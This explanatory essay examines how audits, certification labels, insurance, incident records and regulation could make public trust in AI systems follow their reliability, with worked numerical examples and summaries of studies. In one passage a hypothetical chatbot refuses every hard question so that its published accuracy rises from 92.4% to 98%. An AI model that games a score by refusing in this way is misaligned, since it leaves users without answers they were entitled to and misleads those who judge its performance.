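There are at least two possible explanations for the steady support after the December power cuts. Residents may have decided, sensibly, that stalled cars are weak evidence about the risk of injury. Or they may have grown so used to the cars that even a rise in injuries wouldn't change their minds. An evaluator could distinguish these explanations by asking separately whether people trust the cars to avoid hitting pedestrians and to keep out of the way of ambulances. After the power cuts, trust about ambulances should have fallen more than trust about pedestrians.

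Residents would also need someone to tell them if the cars got worse. Waymo should have about seven injury crashes in ten million miles at its present rate, and 13 if the rate doubled. Few people would notice six more crashes spread across the Bay Area. But an official counting crashes should become suspicious, because a fleet with the present rate would have 13 or more only about one time in 50. Waymo covered roughly 66 million miles in the Bay Area in the 18 months to June 2026, so the official would have ten million miles of data in less than three months.

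## Making trust follow reliability: audits, labels, records and regulators

San Franciscans need somebody to count Waymo's crashes, but they at least know when they are riding in a driverless car. Knowles and Richards (2021) point out in *The Sanction of Authority* that people often encounter AI without realising it, and that nobody could assess every system that affects them. Few people can opt out, so their distrust puts little market pressure on companies.

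Knowles and Richards conclude that ordinary people need assurance from expert auditors who can examine AI systems and regulators who can act against bad ones, and don't need to trust individual systems themselves. In their view, people distrust AI because they don't see anyone doing this work, not because they don't understand the technology. Explaining the technology might even reduce trust, by implying that each person has to decide which systems are safe.

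Airline passengers already behave this way. Most board without knowing the model of aircraft because they expect regulators to ground the dangerous ones. Trusting all aircraft alike is reasonable only while regulators do that. AI is harder to regulate this way because the acceptable error rate depends on the task, so no single approval could cover every use. Knowles and Richards also advise companies and regulators to publicise certificates, successes and the removal of harmful systems. This publicity would inform people if the checks were real, but an authority that checked nothing could publish much the same material.

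O'Neill's remedy for empty publicity is accountability that gives people evidence they can judge for themselves. Hardly anyone can judge a technical audit, but most people can understand who paid for it, how many systems the auditor has rejected, and how often systems it approved turned out to be faulty.

### What a pass is worth

In a hypothetical market of 200 chatbots, 100 are reliable, meaning they meet a stated error rate. A certifier tests all of them. The table compares a lax test with a strict one.

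| | Lax test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable chatbots that pass | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Unreliable chatbots that pass | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Chance that a chatbot with the label is reliable | 95/155 = 61% | 95/105 = 90% |
| Chance that a chatbot that failed is reliable | 5/45 = 11% | 5/95 = 5% |

Without a label, a buyer picking at random has a 50% chance of getting a reliable chatbot. The lax label raises that chance to 61% and the strict one to 90%. A pass multiplies the odds of reliability by the pass rate of reliable chatbots divided by that of unreliable ones, which is 1.6 for the lax test and 9.5 for the strict one. The chance also depends on how many chatbots on the market are reliable. If only one in five were, the lax label would raise the chance to 28% and the strict one to 70%.

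Failing even the lax test is strong evidence that a chatbot is unreliable, but buyers rarely see which chatbots failed. They see only that a label is missing, and if certification is voluntary, that may be because the maker never applied.

Both labels could be the same green tick. If the tick raises public trust by 20 points whichever test a system has passed, the gain fails the causal test for warranted trust, because it would be just as large if the certifier passed every system. A long list of criteria doesn't solve this, since buyers need to know how many bad systems the certifier passes.

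A certifier's supervisor can estimate how often faulty chatbots pass by planting some, just as an office plants errors to test its human reviewers. The supervisor submits 30 chatbots with known faults alongside the real applicants. If three pass, the true pass rate for such chatbots is probably between 2% and 27%. Even at 27%, a labeled chatbot in the original market would have a 78% chance of being reliable, so the supervisor could tell the public that this certifier's label is evidence of reliability.

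### Labels in experiments

More studies have tested whether labels raise trust than whether the gain depends on the quality of the checks behind the label. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each chose two imaginary AI systems, one for a low-stakes task such as recommending music and one for a high-stakes task such as medical diagnosis, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then learned about an existing Swiss label and rated the same systems again as if both had earned it. Trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes systems and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones.

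Nobody in the study rated the systems twice without hearing about the label, so part of the gain may come from people guessing what the researchers hoped to find. The study also tested only one label, so it can't show whether people would have trusted a laxer one less. A company has to meet 35 criteria to earn the label, but the reliability criteria cover matters such as keeping the service running. In separate interviews, some of the 12 participants warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". The label lasts three years, with two audits in that time, but a developer might replace its model several times over the same period.

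*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, but did raise it among those who trusted the institution behind the seal. That is sensible if people can tell strict institutions from lax ones. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, although they understood this kind least. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews similarly mixed evidence and describes a theory that labels raise trust only in systems that do not already seem trustworthy enough.

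Users can learn that a certificate is misleading if they see how each task turns out. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a vendor's summary of an experiment, describes 644 people who used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, they trusted certified systems more than uncertified ones, with average ratings of 3.53 and 3.19. Afterward, their trust depended most on the system's reliability, and poor performance disappointed them more if the system was certified. Certification therefore makes failure more damaging for an honest developer, but only where users notice the failures.

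Accuracy scores may be more useful than a badge. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, built a simulated market in which people could do a task themselves, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Without information about quality, people used AI too little when few of the systems were bad and too much when many were. Seeing each system's accuracy score helped people avoid bad systems enough to offset a doubling in their number. The score was still an incomplete guide, because a system's quality also depended on a second score that people couldn't see.

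Even with complete information, people used good systems less than they should have. A group that saw both scores handed only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% compared with handing over everything. Accuracy figures therefore seem better at helping people choose between systems than at persuading them to use AI at all. Helping them choose matters more, since the aim is for trust to follow reliability. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study of AI labels, reported that some people worried users would find technical figures overwhelming or dull. Showing a single error rate for a task, next to the button that starts it, would probably work better than a page of scores.

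### Audits of AI companies

A printed error rate is no better than the measurement behind it, and at present the developer usually does the measuring. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside experts verify the safety and security claims of the leading AI companies, with access to confidential material such as training processes, internal records and interviews with staff. They define four levels of assurance:

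| Level | What an audit involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, proposed as a minimum |
| 2 | More confidential access and a broader look at the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions and more direct checks | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Can rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

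Audit levels are a good idea because they show buyers how strict an audit was, which a simple pass does not. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies because an accurate audit of one model can still mislead. The company may use a riskier model internally, or it may loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool soon after the audit. They therefore want each finding to lapse automatically once its conditions no longer hold. For example, a certificate for version 4.2 of a tax chatbot would expire on the day the tax office installed version 4.3.

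Practice at the end of 2025 was far from this. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, and rarely for more than a few weeks. They usually tested a model once, although its developer might change it later without telling them. Specialist evaluation groups and government institutes probably employed only a few hundred people full-time on this work. METR's review of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models was one of the few to reach level 1. Although Brundage and colleagues are frank about the weaknesses of current evaluations, several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain business from the proposal.

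### Who pays the checker

The financial industry shows how checking can fail even when it looks rigorous. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that sold mortgage-backed securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Investors who relied on the ratings were not careless, because they trusted the experts, as Knowles and Richards recommend.

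The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Brundage and colleagues blame excessive self-certification and commercial pressure. They also warn about auditors who depend on a few large clients for most of their revenue, citing Enron and Wirecard, whose accounts passed audits before the companies collapsed.

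Letting companies choose their auditor weakens a label even if every auditor is honest. Return to the strict test, which passes 10% of unreliable chatbots, and let each maker try up to five auditors and publish only a pass. If the auditors' mistakes are independent of each other, an unreliable chatbot gets at least one pass with probability

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

Nearly every reliable chatbot passes too, so a labelled chatbot now has a 71% chance of being reliable (1/1.41) instead of 90%, even though nobody lied or took a bribe. A public register could prevent this by listing every audit before it starts, so that buyers would see the four failures as well as the pass.

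Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. They also discuss other sources of funding for audits, including insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator, but don't recommend any one of them because there is little evidence on how well they work.

### Insurance and liability

Insurers are good candidates to pay for audits because they lose money if an audit is too generous. Suppose two systems screen loan applications, and each harmful error costs $50,000 in compensation. System A makes two such errors in 10,000 decisions and system B makes eight, so covering A costs an insurer an average of $10 per decision and covering B costs $40. A buyer can compare these prices without understanding either model, and a better interface wouldn't lower B's price. Insurance, like the weather company's refunds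 for wrong forecasts, costs a company more as its system gets worse.

An insurance premium reflects only harm that somebody has to pay for. If rejected applicants can't find out that an AI system made an error, or can't sue over it, the insurer's expected cost falls to zero and B looks as safe as A. Whether premiums reflect reliability therefore depends on liability law. Insurers also need data to set premiums, and some have excluded harm from AI altogether because the risks are new and potentially huge. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to supply some of that data, so insurance is more likely to follow auditing than to replace it.

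### Incident records

A company can make its incident record look better by reporting less. Suppose company A has 100 serious failures in a year and reports 90, while company B has 200 and reports 20. If both have the same number of customers, A is twice as reliable, but it appears to have more than four times as many failures. If customers leave A for B, other companies will learn to report less.

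The remedy is to check how fully companies report their failures, as well as the failures themselves. An auditor could draw a random sample of each company's activity logs, find the failures in it, and count how many the company had reported. The auditor would find that A reports about 90% of its failures and B about 10%, and could publish corrected totals. Aviation has mandatory incident reporting. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting people who report problems against retaliation, and recording near misses, which often come before a serious failure. For AI, a near miss might be a dangerous answer that a human reviewer caught.

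### What report cards and restaurant grades changed

*The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* explains that, in theory, published performance tables lead patients to choose the better hospitals, and the others improve to win them back. But Prang, Maritz and colleagues (2021) note in *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals’ performance* that earlier studies had found inconsistent effects.

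The best-known cautionary case is heart surgery, where New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on bypass operations in the early 1990s. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002) found in *Is More Information Better?* that hospitals and doctors responded partly by selecting their patients. Treatment used more resources and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients, at least in the short run. NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* also reports some benefit, because more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for them.

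An AI developer could select its questions in a similar way. Say a chatbot gets 98% of easy questions right and 70% of hard ones, and one question in five is hard. Its overall accuracy is 92.4%. If it refuses all the hard questions, its published accuracy rises to 98%, even though it answers the easy ones no better than before. Refusing may be the right policy if a human adviser takes over, but a developer might do it only to raise the score. A performance table should therefore show what share of questions the chatbot refused, and its accuracy on easy and hard questions separately.

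The evidence that restaurant hygiene grades reduce illness is weak, though they were long seen as a success story. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% after Los Angeles County made restaurants display grades in 1998. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that this result did not hold up with better data and methods. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California in the years before 1998. They showed that illness then fell just as sharply in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but found no significant fall compared with the rest of Southern California. The neighbouring counties are the better comparison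 because they had the same outbreak.

Grades can still change where people eat. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project in San Francisco that posted hygiene scores on the review site Yelp. Purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12% compared with the others. An alert shown only on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants with an alert became less likely to get a second one. People saw the information while they were choosing a restaurant, and the alert was rare enough to be informative.

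Readers also have to believe the figures. *Web-Based Public Reporting as a Decision-Making Tool for Consumers of Long-Term Care* examined 40 online report cards in the United States and the United Kingdom and found that 11 did not state where their data came from. Consumers who doubt the data often ignore the report card. Even when consumers believe the data, researchers know little about what they learn from a regulator's rating, according to Kim and Martin in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?*

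### The law in late 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a public body power over AI developers. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market. The Commission can also fine developers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which commits them to independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Brundage and colleagues reported in January that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed. They also judged that two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, covered misuse and unintended behaviour only in part. Neither law covered harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

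The EU presents its AI Act as a way to create trustworthy AI. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt objected in 2023 that the Act confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk. A film recommender that is wrong 40% of the time poses an acceptable risk because a bad film does little harm. A diagnostic system that is wrong 17% of the time may be acceptable where no specialist is available. If both systems carried a "trustworthy AI" mark, people could reasonably but wrongly assume that both are nearly always right.

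Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on whose losses the regulator counts, as with the landlord who screens tenants. Mehrotra and colleagues similarly found that those with the power to define trustworthiness shape what it means. Laux and colleagues conclude that the EU is overstating what its rules can do for trust, and that people may come to trust AI systems more or less than the systems deserve. This is a strong objection to the word "trustworthy" but a weaker one to the rules, because somebody has to decide which risks to allow. A mark that read "approved for use with a human adviser; wrong 5% of the time on refunds" would avoid most of the confusion.

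### When users should trust a regulator

A large fine deters nobody if the regulator never looks. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, analyse this with evolutionary game theory, in which people copy whoever is doing better. Let x be the share of users who trust AI and z the share of regulators who do their job. A developer gains by building a safe system if

fine × x × z > extra cost of safety.

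With a fine of 40, a safety cost of 10 and universal use, developers earn more by being safe as long as more than a quarter of regulators do their job. But in the basic model, regulators receive the same funding whether they check or not, so those who don't check always do better and others copy them. Eventually the share of regulators who check approaches zero, and even a fine of a million has no effect.

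Paying regulators for each violation they catch helps only partly, because there is too little to catch once most developers behave well. If checking costs a regulator 2 and each catch brings a net reward of 10, checking is worthwhile only while more than 20% of developers are unsafe. Alalawi and colleagues found a better solution, in which users can see each regulator's record and use AI only if the record is good. Regulators in the model are funded only when people use AI, so a bad record costs them money even if every developer is safe. This arrangement fits private auditors, who can lose business, better than public agencies, whose budgets rarely depend on how many people use a chatbot.

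*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how much users should check AI systems for themselves, treating trust as checking less often. Suppose a developer earns 10 each time a customer uses its system, safety costs 3 per use, and the fine for an unsafe system is 1 per use. If the customer never checks, the developer earns 7 per use with a safe system and 9 with an unsafe one, so it skips the safety work. If the customer checks every time and leaves after one bad experience, an unsafe system earns the developer 9 in total, while a safe one earns it 70 over ten uses.

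Checking has a cost, so when every system is safe, customers who have stopped checking are slightly better off. Others copy them until unsafe systems become profitable again. A fine above 3 prevents this, because an unsafe system then earns less than a safe one even from customers who never check. Bashir and colleagues found that systems end up both safe and widely used when the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety and users can still afford to check occasionally. A customer who checks the first five of 100 uses and then one in ten spends less than 15% of what checking every time would cost.

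These are models rather than observations, and in them a check always reveals whether the system is safe. A real user who rereads a chatbot's tax advice may still miss the error. For that person, the only easy and informative check may be to look up a recent audit, which again requires an auditor with a record worth trusting.

### Regulators whom people distrust

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 86% of Americans support making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development, and that 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But Americans may not agree on who is independent. Confidence in the US government to regulate AI has shifted along party lines, so a federal seal of approval would probably persuade different people after each change of president.

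Good news from a certifier, like the tax office's own figures on its chatbot, does little to persuade people who distrust the source. The certifier can give them better evidence by publishing results that are damaging to itself or its clients, such as the applicants it rejected, the certificates it withdrew and the faulty systems it passed by mistake. It can also let a hostile expert repeat a random sample of its tests. If a consumer group and an industry body that usually disagree get the same error rate, people who trust either one have a reason to believe that figure.

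### The final test

Suppose a government introduces audits and labels and wants to know whether they have made trust follow reliability. It needs at least three systems: one that has become more reliable, one that has become less reliable and one that has stayed the same. It surveys 2,000 people in each of two cities before the auditors publish the new error rates and another 2,000 in each city three months later. The changes in the share who would depend on each chatbot might be:

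| | Errors per 100 answers, before and after | Change in trust, Riverton | Change in trust, Lakeside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 8, then 2 | +9 | +9 |
| Chatbot B | 2, then 8 | −11 | +4 |
| Chatbot C | 4, then 4 | 0 | +5 |

With samples of this size, the margin of error on each change is about 3 points. A government that surveyed opinion only about chatbot A would conclude that the labels worked equally well in both cities. One that averaged the results for all three chatbots would prefer Lakeside, where trust rose by 6 points while Riverton's fell slightly. But Lakeside failed the test because trust there only rose, even if some of the rise was deserved. Its residents came to trust chatbot B more as its error rate quadrupled, perhaps because they had seen advertisements for "certified AI".

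Riverton's result is much better but doesn't yet show that the published error rates caused the changes, since B's users may have noticed the errors themselves. To find out, the government can send the audit results to a random half of households in each city before the second survey. If trust in B falls more among those households than among the rest, people are learning from the audits. The government should also check whether trust in A rises more among them, because if the scheme only spreads bad news, people will trust systems too little after they improve.

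If trust does not follow the error rates, the next task is to find where the connection broke:

| What the evaluator finds | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh sample of B's answers has more errors than the auditor published | The auditor missed the decline | Who does the audit, who pays for it or how often it happens |
| The published rate is right, but few residents have seen it | The information didn't reach them | Where it appears |
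| Residents have seen it but think the auditor would publish anything | They distrust the auditor | Let a critic repeat the tests |
| Residents believe it but still depend on B for high-stakes tasks | They don't see what the rate means for them | Express it as errors in their own task, with the likely cost |

The government should repeat the test after the next big update, with different systems improving and declining. If it skips this and treats Lakeside's 6-point rise as a success, its polls will keep looking good while random samples of chatbot B's answers show more errors and more people act on them.
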